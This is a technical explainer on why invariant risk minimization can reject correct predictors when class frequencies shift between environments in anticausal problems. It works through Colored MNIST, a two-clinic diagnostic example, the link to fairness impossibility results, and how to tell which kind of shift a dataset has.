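# Label-prior shift in anticausal problems: why invariant risk minimization rejects correct predictors, and what to use instead

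## Background: environments, causal direction and invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a predictive model on data from several sources so that it stays accurate on a new source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method because machine learning models can often do well on their training data by relying on a cue that has little to do with what they are meant to recognise. How well IRM works depends partly on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features, and on how common each class is in each source.

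### Spurious features and environments

The usual example is a network trained to distinguish cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the photographs and looks for the model with the lowest average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. In the pooled data a green background predicts "cow" very well, so the trained network relies on it and misclassifies cows on a sandy beach.

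Arjovsky and colleagues point out that practitioners usually shuffle data from different places together before training, which discards the information needed to detect the problem. IRM keeps the sources apart. An *environment* is one source of data, such as a clinic, a year or a website, with its own joint distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ of features $X$ and label $Y$. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, the link between grass and cows is strong in both but not equally strong. Grass is then a *spurious feature*, meaning one whose association with the label differs between environments and may reverse after deployment. The aim is a predictor $f$ with a low $\max_e R^e(f)$, where $R^e(f)$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and the maximum runs over every environment the model might face, including those with no training data.

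The same paper illustrates the difficulty with a small regression example. Let $X_1$ be random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise with variance 1. There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2$ equal to 10 and 20. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 in both. A regression on both variables puts weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and almost no weight on $X_1$. ERM therefore produces a predictor that relies mostly on $X_2$, and an intervention on $X_2$ makes its predictions worthless. The theory behind IRM is built around this pairing of a stable feature that causes the label with an unstable feature that is an effect of it.

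### The IRM condition

A *representation* $\Phi(X)$ is a function of the raw features on which a final classifier $w$ works. It might keep the shape of the animal and drop the background. The IRM condition is that a single classifier $w$ is optimal on top of $\Phi(X)$ in every training environment at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

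Among the representations that meet the condition, IRM selects the one with the lowest total loss. Without the loss requirement, a representation that discards nearly all the information in the input could qualify.

For the usual losses, the condition is a statement about conditional probabilities. Take all the examples in environment $e$ with the same representation, $\Phi(X)=h$, and let $p$ be the share of them with $Y=1$. The classifier has to give all of these examples one predicted probability $q$. Their average log loss is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at exactly $q=p$. With squared loss and a numerical label, the best prediction is the mean of $Y$ at $h$. Since $w$ can be any function, it can take its best value at each $h$ separately, and one $w$ can therefore be optimal in two environments only if

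$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$$

for every $h$ that occurs in both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, state this equivalence for squared and logistic loss. When the label takes the values 0 and 1, its mean is the probability of class 1, so the whole of $P_e(Y\mid\Phi(X))$ has to match across environments. When the label is a quantity such as blood pressure, only the mean has to match, and the spread around it may vary.

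### IRMv1, the practical form

The condition contains a separate optimization problem for each environment, which makes direct training intractable. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. In their practical version, IRMv1, $\Phi$ is the entire predictor. For a two-class task its output is a logit, meaning the log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$ of the predicted probability $p$. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

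The first term is the ordinary loss in environment $e$, as in ERM. In the second term, $w$ is a scalar that multiplies the output and stays fixed at 1 during training. The gradient measures how fast the loss in that environment would change if all the outputs were scaled up or down slightly. If it is zero, no rescaling lowers the loss, and the predictor is optimal in this limited sense. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily a nonzero gradient is penalized, and setting $\lambda=0$ gives ERM.

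For log loss the gradient has a simple form. Write $s$ for the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Then

$$\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[(s(\Phi(X))-Y)\,\Phi(X)\big].$$

A positive value means the outputs are too extreme for that environment, and a negative value means they are not extreme enough. A feature whose reliability varies between environments tends to produce positive values in some and negative values in others, because the predictor maps the feature to the same outputs in every environment.

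The penalty is weaker than the condition it replaces. A predictor that always outputs zero has zero penalty, so only the loss term excludes it. Kamath and colleagues found a more serious gap in an example with two binary features. The stable feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and the spurious one disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments. When the spurious feature's disagreement rises to 90%, the full IRM solution has a squared loss of 0.18, ERM has 0.28, and the version that only checks a scalar multiplier has 0.38. IRMv1 has the same problem. Class frequencies do not cause this weakness, because both classes are equally likely throughout the example.

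### Colored MNIST

The test that made IRM known uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final one, so a classifier that identified every digit correctly would predict the final label correctly 75% of the time. Then they colour the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

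In the 2019 results, the ERM model reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment, while the IRM model reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model given only greyscale images reached 73.0% in the test environment, close to the ceiling of 75%.

Comparing two simple predictors shows how the penalty accounts for the difference. The colour rule fits the pooled data best when it outputs the log-odds of 85%, about 1.73 for red and −1.73 for green. Its gradient is +0.087 in the first training environment and −0.087 in the second, which adds $0.015\lambda$ to the objective. The digit rule is right 75% of the time in each environment, so its gradient is zero in both. Summed over environments, the log loss is 0.85 for the colour rule and 1.12 for the digit rule. ERM therefore favours the colour rule, but IRMv1 favours the digit rule once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

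Scores on Colored MNIST depend a good deal on tuning. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) records that the standard practice on this benchmark is to choose settings by accuracy in the test environment. The scores are therefore evidence of what a method can reach with favourable settings, which someone without labels from the new environment may not find.

Each class makes up about half of the images in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues mention in passing that $P_e(Y)$ is identical across environments, but IRM's success on the task depends on this, since the method can fail when class frequencies differ between environments.

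Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) provide the most favourable recent evidence for IRM in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They compared IRMv1 with ERM on three text datasets, created a spurious feature in three ways in each, and reversed the feature's association with the label in the test. They trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language encoder. IRM scored higher than ERM in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data that resembled the training data. In one set-up, the task was to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions, and they inserted a meaningless word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. ERM scored 14.7% and IRM 72.8%. Class shares were balanced and constant throughout, and Grunenwald and colleagues limit their claim about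 tasks of this kind, where the label causes the text, to that situation.

Results on less contrived data are weaker. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) cites standard benchmarks from 2021 on which methods for generalizing to new environments do not consistently beat ERM when tested under the same protocol. It attributes part of this failure to a mismatch between the structure the methods assume and the structure of real problems. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 case study of natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) in which IRM gained little over ERM on naturally occurring data.

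### Causal and anticausal problems

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) use causal direction to explain why a relation between features and label might stay the same across environments. They call $P(\text{effect}\mid\text{cause})$ the mechanism and assume that it is independent of $P(\text{cause})$, meaning that neither distribution carries information about the other. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change with it. For example, a flu season raises the number of people who are ill, but it need not alter the chance that someone with flu coughs. The reverse conditional, $P(\text{cause}\mid\text{effect})$, depends on both the mechanism and the frequency of the cause, so it can change when either does. Schölkopf and colleagues adopt the independence assumption for the simple case of one cause and one effect with no hidden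 common cause.

In a *causal problem* the features cause the label, as when a model predicts how a cell will splice genetic material from the genomic sequence. In an *anticausal problem* the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Schölkopf and colleagues count digit recognition as anticausal because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, though others disagree. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, consider anticausal problems ubiquitous in practice, for instance when a model infers a person's sentiment from behaviour or an object from its picture.

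The product rule of probability gives two ways to write the joint distribution in an environment, and both are always correct:

$$P_e(X,Y)=P_e(X)\,P_e(Y\mid X)=P_e(Y)\,P_e(X\mid Y).$$

The causal direction determines which of the four factors should be free of the subscript $e$. In a causal problem the mechanism is $P(Y\mid X)$, so

$$P_e(X,Y)=P_e(X)\,P(Y\mid X).$$

A change in $P_e(X)$ with $P(Y\mid X)$ fixed is a *covariate shift*. In an anticausal problem the mechanism is $P(X\mid Y)$, so

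$$P_e(X,Y)=P_e(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

The *class prior*, $P_e(Y)$, is the share of each class in environment $e$. A *label-prior shift*, also called label shift, target shift or prior probability shift, is a change in the class prior while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a medical example. A clinic trains a pneumonia detector in August on the previous year's X-rays, of which 0.1% come from patients with pneumonia. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. The disease may look the same on an X-ray as it did before, and more people simply have it. For the same reason a cough becomes better evidence of pneumonia during an outbreak. Bayes' rule shows where the class prior enters:

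$$P_e(Y=y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid Y=y)\,P_e(Y=y)}{\sum_{y'}P(X\mid Y=y')\,P_e(Y=y')}.$$

Lipton and colleagues call a fixed $P(X\mid Y)$ a strong assumption, but one that is reasonable in many practical situations. It can hardly hold for every feature when some are spurious. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a system that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the photographs. The link between such factors and the disease can differ from clinic to clinic, but the damage the disease does to blood vessels should not. In an anticausal problem with spurious features, $P(X\mid Y)$ can therefore stay fixed for the relevant features while it changes for the spurious ones, and the class prior can change as well.

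### Three conditions of independence

Methods that learn a stable representation differ in what they hold constant. Let $E$ be the environment an example comes from, and let $\perp$ denote statistical independence. Wang and Veitch distinguish three conditions in the literature. The table gives the values for each condition on Colored MNIST, first for the two training environments and then for the test environment, with the class shares rounded to one half.

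| Condition | In words | Φ(X) = whether the digit is 5–9 | Φ(X) = colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y\perp E\mid\Phi(X)$ | Examples with the same representation have the same label probabilities in every environment | Probability of label 1 given 5–9: 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | Probability of label 1 given red: 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 |
| $\Phi(X)\perp E\mid Y$ | Within each class, the representation has the same distribution in every environment (class-conditional matching) | Probability of 5–9 given label 1: 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | Probability of red given label 1: 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 |
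| $\Phi(X)\perp E$ | The representation has the same distribution in every environment, without regard to class (overall matching) | Share of 5–9: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Share of red: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

Wang and Veitch describe IRM as a relaxation of $Y\perp E\mid\Phi(X)$, because it requires only the best prediction at each value of $\Phi(X)$ to be the same in every environment. For a two-class label with log loss and an unrestricted classifier, the two requirements coincide. Overall matching cannot exclude colour in this task, since half of the images are red in every environment. The other two conditions both exclude colour and keep the digit. They agree because, by Bayes' rule, if $P(\Phi(X)\mid Y)$ and the class prior are both the same in every environment, $P(Y\mid\Phi(X))$ must be too. This agreement depends on the equal class priors that Arjovsky and colleagues built into the task.

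## How a change in class frequencies makes a correct predictor fail

When class priors differ between environments, a feature can satisfy class-conditional matching but violate the IRM condition. Its distribution within each class is the same in every environment, but the best prediction from it differs. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the difference.

### The class prior shifts every log-odds by the same constant

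Take a label with two classes and write $\pi_e$ for $P_e(Y=1)$, the share of class 1 in environment $e$. Let $x$ be a value of features whose distribution within each class is the same in every environment. Bayes' rule gives $P_e(Y=1\mid x)$ and $P_e(Y=0\mid x)$ the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

$$\frac{P_e(Y=1\mid x)}{P_e(Y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi_e}{1-\pi_e}.$$

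The fraction $P(x\mid Y=1)/P(x\mid Y=0)$ is the *likelihood ratio*. It measures the evidence that the features carry about the label, apart from the class prior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P_e(Y=1\mid x)}{P_e(Y=0\mid x)}=\ln\frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}+\ln\frac{\pi_e}{1-\pi_e}.$$

Only the last term depends on the environment $e$, and it does not depend on $x$. Moving to an environment with a different class prior therefore adds the same constant to the log-odds of every example. The examples stay in the same order, from least to most likely to belong to class 1. Their probabilities all move in the same direction, but those near one half change much more than those near 0 or 1.

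In the model from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), the label $y$ is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise, and the stable features $z$ are normally distributed with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The log-odds of the label given $z$ are $(2\mu/\sigma^2)\cdot z+\ln(\eta/(1-\eta))$, so the class prior affects the intercept but not the slope. Rosenfeld and colleagues hold $\eta$ fixed across environments, so label-prior shift does not cause their negative results about IRM, such as its need in the linear case for more environments than there are unstable feature dimensions.

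With $K$ classes there is one offset per class. If the class priors change from $P_e(Y=k)$ to $P_{e'}(Y=k)$, then

$$P_{e'}(Y=k\mid x)\;\propto\;P_e(Y=k\mid x)\cdot\frac{P_{e'}(Y=k)}{P_e(Y=k)},$$

which amounts to adding $\ln\big(P_{e'}(Y=k)/P_e(Y=k)\big)$ to the classifier's output for class $k$. Suppose flu, a cold and pneumonia are equally common in one environment, and a patient's symptoms there give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Where the shares are 10%, 80% and 10%, the same symptoms give 0.16, 0.77 and 0.06, and a cold replaces flu as the most likely diagnosis. Grunenwald and colleagues present the argument for any number of classes in an appendix, and conclude that one shared predictor conflicts with the predictors that Bayes' rule requires in the separate environments.

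### Two clinics with the same test

A diagnostic test is positive for 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and negative for 80% of healthy ones (its specificity). Two clinics use it, one where 50% of patients are ill and one where 10% are.

Of 1,000 patients at the 50% clinic, 500 are ill, of whom 450 test positive, and 500 are healthy, of whom 100 test positive. A patient with a positive result is ill with probability 450/550, or 0.818. Of the 450 patients with a negative result, 50 are ill, a probability of 0.111. At the 10% clinic, 90 ill and 180 healthy patients test positive, while 10 ill and 720 healthy patients test negative. The probability of illness there is 90/270, or 0.333, after a positive result and 10/730, or 0.014, after a negative one.

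| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 | 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 |
| Chance of illness, 50% clinic | 0.818 | 0.111 |
| Log-odds, 50% clinic | 1.504 | −2.079 |
| Chance of illness, 10% clinic | 0.333 | 0.014 |
| Log-odds, 10% clinic | −0.693 | −4.277 |

Both log-odds are lower at the 10% clinic by $\ln 9 \approx 2.197$, as the formula predicts, because the prior odds of illness are 1 to 9 there and 1 to 1 at the other clinic. The test works equally well at both clinics, but no single classifier based on its result is optimal at both, so the test result fails the IRM condition.

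A representation that ignores the test result also fails the condition, because the best prediction is then 0.5 for every patient at one clinic and 0.1 for every patient at the other. No representation computed from the test result alone meets the condition. Wang and Veitch conclude more generally that typically no representation satisfies IRM in an anticausal problem with label-prior shift.

If the 10% clinic uses the probabilities that are correct at the 50% clinic, its average log loss is 0.432, when 0.225 is possible. Ignoring the test and giving every patient a 10% chance of illness would lower the loss to 0.325. If the clinic calls a patient ill whenever the predicted probability exceeds one half, it classifies 81% of patients correctly. It would classify 90% correctly by calling everyone healthy.

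### What the IRMv1 penalty does to the correct predictors

The predictor that is correct at the 50% clinic outputs 1.504 after a positive test and −2.079 after a negative one. Its IRMv1 gradient, the average of $(s(\Phi(X))-Y)\,\Phi(X)$, is zero at that clinic, because the predicted probability equals the true share of ill patients at each result. At the 10% clinic, 27% of tests are positive and 73% negative, and the gradient is

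$$0.27\,(0.818-0.333)(1.504)+0.73\,(0.111-0.014)(-2.079)\approx 0.197-0.148=0.049.$$

The penalty uses its square, 0.0024. The effect on the objective depends on the weight $\lambda$, which varies widely in practice. Grunenwald and colleagues use 100 in their main experiments, while Arjovsky and colleagues weight the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the loss in their sample code. The correct predictor's weighted penalty is 0.24 at a weight of 100, about 24 at 10,000 and about 240 at 100,000. Its log loss, summed over the two clinics, is 0.85. A useless predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance of illness has a summed loss of 1.39 and no penalty, so its IRMv1 objective is lower than the correct predictor's once $\lambda$ exceeds about 223.

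The table compares it with other predictors. The last row belongs to a predictor that can also tell which clinic a patient comes from.

| Predictor | Chance of illness after positive / negative test | Log loss, 50% clinic | Log loss, 10% clinic | Gradient, 50% clinic | Gradient, 10% clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the 50% clinic | 0.818 / 0.111 | 0.418 | 0.432 | 0 | 0.049 |
| Correct at the 10% clinic | 0.333 / 0.014 | 0.755 | 0.225 | 0.372 | 0 |
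| ERM, both clinics weighted equally | 0.659 / 0.051 | 0.465 | 0.298 | 0.022 | −0.022 |
| Correct where 37% are ill | 0.729 / 0.070 | 0.435 | 0.342 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Test result and clinic | The correct values for each clinic | 0.418 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor that would be correct at a clinic with about 37% ill patients has zero penalty, although it is correct at neither of the two clinics. This happens because the penalty checks only a scalar multiplier. Since the test has the same error rates everywhere, the gradient in any clinic is a weighted average, $\pi_e G_1+(1-\pi_e)G_0$, where $G_1$ is the average of $(s(\Phi)-1)\Phi$ among ill patients and $G_0$ is the average of $s(\Phi)\Phi$ among healthy ones. If the weighted average is zero at two different class priors, $G_1$ and $G_0$ must both be zero, so the gradient is zero at every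 class prior. For this test, that happens with the predictor for 37% ill patients, and for a test with equal sensitivity and specificity, it happens with the predictor for 50%.

So if the test result were the only feature, IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ would still use it, but its probabilities would be wrong for both clinics. The failure is milder here because IRMv1 differs from the full condition, a gap that Kamath and colleagues demonstrated with constant class priors. This gap gives little protection once other features are available, because training then also compares the predictor's loss with that of predictors that use them. Wang and Veitch trained IRMv1 on a two-feature task with varying class priors, described in the section on rebalancing, and the resulting predictor still used the spurious feature.

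### A mark that identifies the clinic

Suppose each patient's record includes a photograph, and each clinic's camera marks its photographs with a different stamp. Let $\Phi(X)$ consist of the test result and the stamp. The stamp reveals the clinic, so $E$ adds no information once $\Phi(X)$ is known, and $Y\perp E\mid\Phi(X)$ holds trivially. The IRM condition compares environments only at values of the representation that occur in both, and no value that includes the stamp occurs in both.

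A classifier on this representation can predict 0.818 or 0.111 for patients with one stamp, depending on the test result, and 0.333 or 0.014 for patients with the other. Its summed log loss is 0.64, the lowest possible given the test result and the clinic's identity. IRM therefore selects this representation, because it has the lowest loss among those that meet IRM's condition. Even the stamp alone meets the condition, with predictions of 0.5 for one clinic and 0.1 for the other.

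Label-prior shift makes the stamp useful. If both clinics had the same share of ill patients, the stamp would add no information to the test result, so no training method would gain by using it. With shares of 50% and 10%, using the stamp lowers the summed loss to 0.64, from 0.76 for the best single fixed classifier that uses only the test result.

At a third clinic, the camera leaves a stamp that the classifier has never seen, so training does not determine what the classifier will output. If 30% of the patients there are ill, the correct probabilities of illness are 0.659 after a positive test and 0.051 after a negative one. ERM on the test result alone gives exactly these values, because 30% of patients are also ill when the two training clinics are pooled in equal numbers. The match is a coincidence, but ERM without the stamp would at least base its prediction on the test.

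This loophole exists whenever the environment can be inferred from the input. For such data, Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020) prove in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* that any representation that keeps all the information about the label satisfies the IRM constraints, together with the predictor that ERM would put on top of it. In their own data, each environment is a set of molecules with the same scaffold (the core that remains when the side chains are removed), so the environment can be inferred from the molecule. One of their toxicity datasets has 1,600 scaffolds, 75% of which occur in only one molecule. In the Thai eye clinics described above, differences in lighting and camera wear could reveal the environment, as the stamp does.

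Jin and colleagues close this loophole by holding out one environment at a time and measuring *regret*, the extra loss there of a predictor trained on the other environments compared with one trained on the held-out environment. A representation that includes a camera stamp can fail this check, because the stamp was absent from the other environments' training data. Under label-prior shift, a representation that uses only the test result also fails. The 50% clinic's predictor has a loss 0.207 higher than the best possible at the 10% clinic, and the 10% clinic's predictor has a loss 0.337 higher than the best possible at the 50% clinic. This regret comes entirely from the difference in class priors, since the test is equally reliable at both clinics.

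Constant class priors do not remove every false solution of this kind. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that nearly minimizes the penalized objective and closely matches the ideal predictor on the training data. In environments far enough from the training ones, this predictor behaves like the ERM solution on nearly all examples. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorize them.

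### Why the two invariances exclude each other

The two-clinic result holds for every representation, apart from one special case. Let $\Phi(X)$ satisfy class-conditional matching, $\Phi(X)\perp E\mid Y$, and write $p_1(h)$ and $p_0(h)$ for the probability that $\Phi(X)=h$ in class 1 and class 0. Neither depends on the environment. For a continuous representation, read them as densities. By Bayes' rule,

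$$P_e(Y=1\mid\Phi(X)=h)=\frac{\pi_e\,p_1(h)}{\pi_e\,p_1(h)+(1-\pi_e)\,p_0(h)}.$$

Suppose some value $h$ occurs in both classes, so that $p_1(h)$ and $p_0(h)$ are both positive. The right-hand side then strictly increases with $\pi_e$, so two environments with different class priors have different label probabilities at $h$, which contradicts $Y\perp E\mid\Phi(X)$. Therefore, if both conditions hold and the class priors differ, no value of $\Phi(X)$ occurs in both classes, and the representation separates the classes perfectly.

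When only the label prior changes between environments, every function of the features satisfies class-conditional matching, so a representation can meet the IRM condition only if it identifies the label without error.

With more than two classes, the exception is wider. For example, if there are three diseases, A, B and C, a representation might recognize C with certainty but be unable to distinguish A from B. If C becomes more common while A and B remain as common as each other, patients without C still have a 50% chance of A, and both conditions hold. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves the incompatibility for any number of classes under an assumption that excludes such cases. It assumes that some prediction has positive probability under every true class. The incompatibility then follows from the $K$-class formula, because at a value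 of the representation that every class can produce, the label probabilities can be equal in two environments only if the ratios between all the class priors are equal, which makes the priors themselves equal.

### The same theorem in research on fairness

Fairness researchers know this conflict well. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) notes that both fields try to match some statistic across a variable, which is the environment in invariant learning and membership of a sensitive group in fairness. Let $A$ be the group and $R$ the model's score. *Separation*, also called equalized odds, requires $R\perp A\mid Y$, so that people with the same true outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group, which implies equal error rates. *Sufficiency* requires $Y\perp A\mid R$, so that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in every group. A score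 is *calibrated by group* if that chance also equals the score. Replacing $A$ with $E$ and $R$ with $\Phi(X)$ turns separation into class-conditional matching and sufficiency into $Y\perp E\mid\Phi(X)$.

IRM is closest to calibration. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) observes that IRM imposes a separate constraint in each environment, requiring the mean label at each output $o$ to equal $s(o)$, the probability that the output represents. The mean labels match across environments only because each of them equals $s(o)$. A predictor that satisfies IRM is therefore calibrated in every environment, and the two-clinic example shows why a test with fixed error rates cannot be.

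The fairness theorem came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) recounts that one side defined fairness as equal false positive rates across racial groups, while the other required that people labelled high-risk be rearrested at the same rate in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can be both calibrated within groups and balanced within each outcome class only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. Neither condition held in the COMPAS data, so no score could have satisfied both sides.

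Chouldechova's version applies to yes-or-no predictions, and for these the conflict is a single line of algebra. If PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct, then

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

This is the odds formula from the beginning of the section, applied to a positive result. Two groups with the same error rates and different base rates cannot have the same PPV, just as a positive test means an 82% chance of illness at one clinic and 33% at the other. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan state the general result for separation and sufficiency in their textbook on fairness and machine learning, assuming that every combination of group, score and outcome has positive probability. For a binary label, this assumption excludes scores at which only one outcome occurs in some group, as *Enhancing Fairness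 through Reweighting* (2024) explains.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem from scores to representations and measures its effect. On Adult, a standard income-prediction dataset, they compared ordinary training with training that enforces class-conditional matching between groups. In one comparison, matching reduced the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.08 but worsened calibration. Recalibrating the score requires adding a separate constant to each group's log-odds, and the difference between the groups' constants rose from 0.32 to 1.80. In the two-clinic example, the corresponding difference is $\ln 9$, or 2.20.

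The theorem does not determine which of the two properties to keep. In fairness research, people disagree about this partly because they hold different values. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019), for instance, prefers calibration and calls separation a fundamentally unhelpful criterion. For prediction across environments, the choice depends more on how the data arise. If a disease produces the same symptoms everywhere but its frequency varies, separation holds for the symptoms, and a method that requires sufficiency imposes a condition the data cannot satisfy.

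### The original theory excludes interventions on the label

None of this contradicts the theorems in the original paper, because label-prior shift lies outside their assumptions. Arjovsky and colleagues describe environments as interventions on a causal model. Each variable in the model is a function of its direct causes, or *parents*, and some noise, and an intervention replaces one or more of these functions. An intervention counts as valid only if it satisfies

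$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\text{Pa}(Y)]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\text{Pa}(Y)],$$

where $\text{Pa}(Y)$ stands for the parents of the label. The variance of $Y$ given its parents may change within a finite range. Everything else about the features may change freely, as long as the causal graph contains no cycles.

In a purely anticausal problem, such as the two clinics, the label has no parents in the model, so the requirement reduces to $\mathbb{E}[Y^e]=\mathbb{E}[Y]$. The mean of a label with values 0 and 1 is the class prior $\pi$, so the class prior must stay fixed. The definition therefore excludes label-prior shift, which is an intervention on $Y$ itself. The definition allows the variance to change, but a binary label's variance is $\pi(1-\pi)$, so it cannot change while the mean is fixed.

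Arjovsky and colleagues exclude changes to the way $Y$ arises because arbitrary changes of this kind would make prediction impossible. But a change in the class prior is far from arbitrary, since it alters one number per class and leaves the evidence in the features intact. Wang and Veitch criticize this line of work for defining environments by interventions on any variable except the label. They argue that the best invariant predictor is then the one based on the label's parents, which leaves out problems in which $Y$ causes $X$. If the two clinics followed the theory literally, they would ignore the test, because illness has no parents among the features.

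"Invariant Risk Minimization" ends with a dialogue in which one character says that predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray may be an anticausal task, and expects a search for invariance to help. The paper's formal definition gives less reason for that hope. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider two environments that differ only in the class prior, which is one half in one and nine tenths in the other. They use this example to show that overall matching fails, but do not apply it to IRM.

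### When the harm is small

Label-prior shift does not always matter much. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the log prior odds between training and use. For small $\Delta$, a predictor that is correct for the old class prior has an excess log loss in the new environment of approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^2\;\mathbb{E}_{e'}\big[p(X)\,(1-p(X))\big],$$

where $p(X)$ is the correct probability of class 1 there. The term $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$ and vanishes when the features determine the label. The harm is thus small if the class prior hardly changes or if the labels are nearly deterministic. A theorem in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) contains similar factors. It shows that any score close to the best possible must violate separation by at least the noise in the task times the variation in base rates, less a term that shrinks as the score improves.

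The clinic example illustrates both cases. If 45% of the second clinic's patients were ill instead of 10%, using the first clinic's predictor there would add 0.0025 to the log loss, compared with 0.207 in the original example. If the shares stay at 50% and 10% but the sensitivity and specificity rise to 0.999, the log-odds still differ by $\ln 9$. However, the chance of illness after a positive test is 0.999 at one clinic and 0.991 at the other, and the excess loss is about 0.002. Image recognition may often resemble this second case. Arjovsky and colleagues mention in their dialogue that datasets often use several human annotators per image to make the label as close as possible to a function of the image.

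Wang and Veitch are fairly optimistic about anticausal problems. Once a representation is free of spurious features, the loss in a new environment is the old loss with each class reweighted by the change in its share, so it can grow only in proportion to that change. In the two-clinic example, the largest weight is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, for healthy patients. They consider limited shifts common in practice and conclude that a predictor on such a representation will often be nearly optimal. But training with IRM may not produce such a representation. Even when the shift is mild, from 50% to 45%, the correct predictor's IRMv1 penalty rises from 0.004 at a penalty weight of 100 to 0.38 at 10,000, which is comparable to differences in loss between features.

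Rare classes need particular care because a small change in percentage points can be a large change in log-odds. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 1%, the log prior odds increase by 2.31, more than the difference between the 50% clinic and the 10% clinic.

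## Finding out which kind of shift the data have

IRM suits problems where $P(Y\mid X)$ is stable across environments for the features that matter, and class-conditional matching suits problems where $P(X\mid Y)$ is stable. Someone with labelled data from several environments can often tell which kind of problem they have by working out how the labels arose, counting the examples of each class in each environment, testing which of the two distributions is stable, and checking that the way the data were split into environments did not create the shift.

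### Step 1: work out how the labels arose

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give a practical test of causal direction. If editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label, the image causes the label. Their example is magnified photographs of skin lesions. A biopsy result comes from the tissue, so editing the photograph would not change it. The result stands in for the disease, which causes the lesion's appearance, so predicting it from the photograph is an anticausal task. But in a routine examination, a doctor looks at the lesion and calls it benign, suspicious or malignant. Editing the picture could change that verdict, so predicting it is a causal task, even if the photographs are the same.

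Other labels are harder to classify as causal or anticausal. A radiology report seems to be caused by the scan, but Castro and colleagues point out that the radiologist may have relied more on a blood test. They recommend recording who or what produced the labels, under which policy, and how patients entered the dataset.

Doctors refer patients for biopsy only if the lesion looks suspicious. If one clinic refers more readily than another, its biopsied lesions will look milder within each class. $P(X\mid Y)$ then differs between the clinics, even though the disease affects the skin in the same way at both. The shift in an anticausal task is therefore not always a pure label-prior shift.

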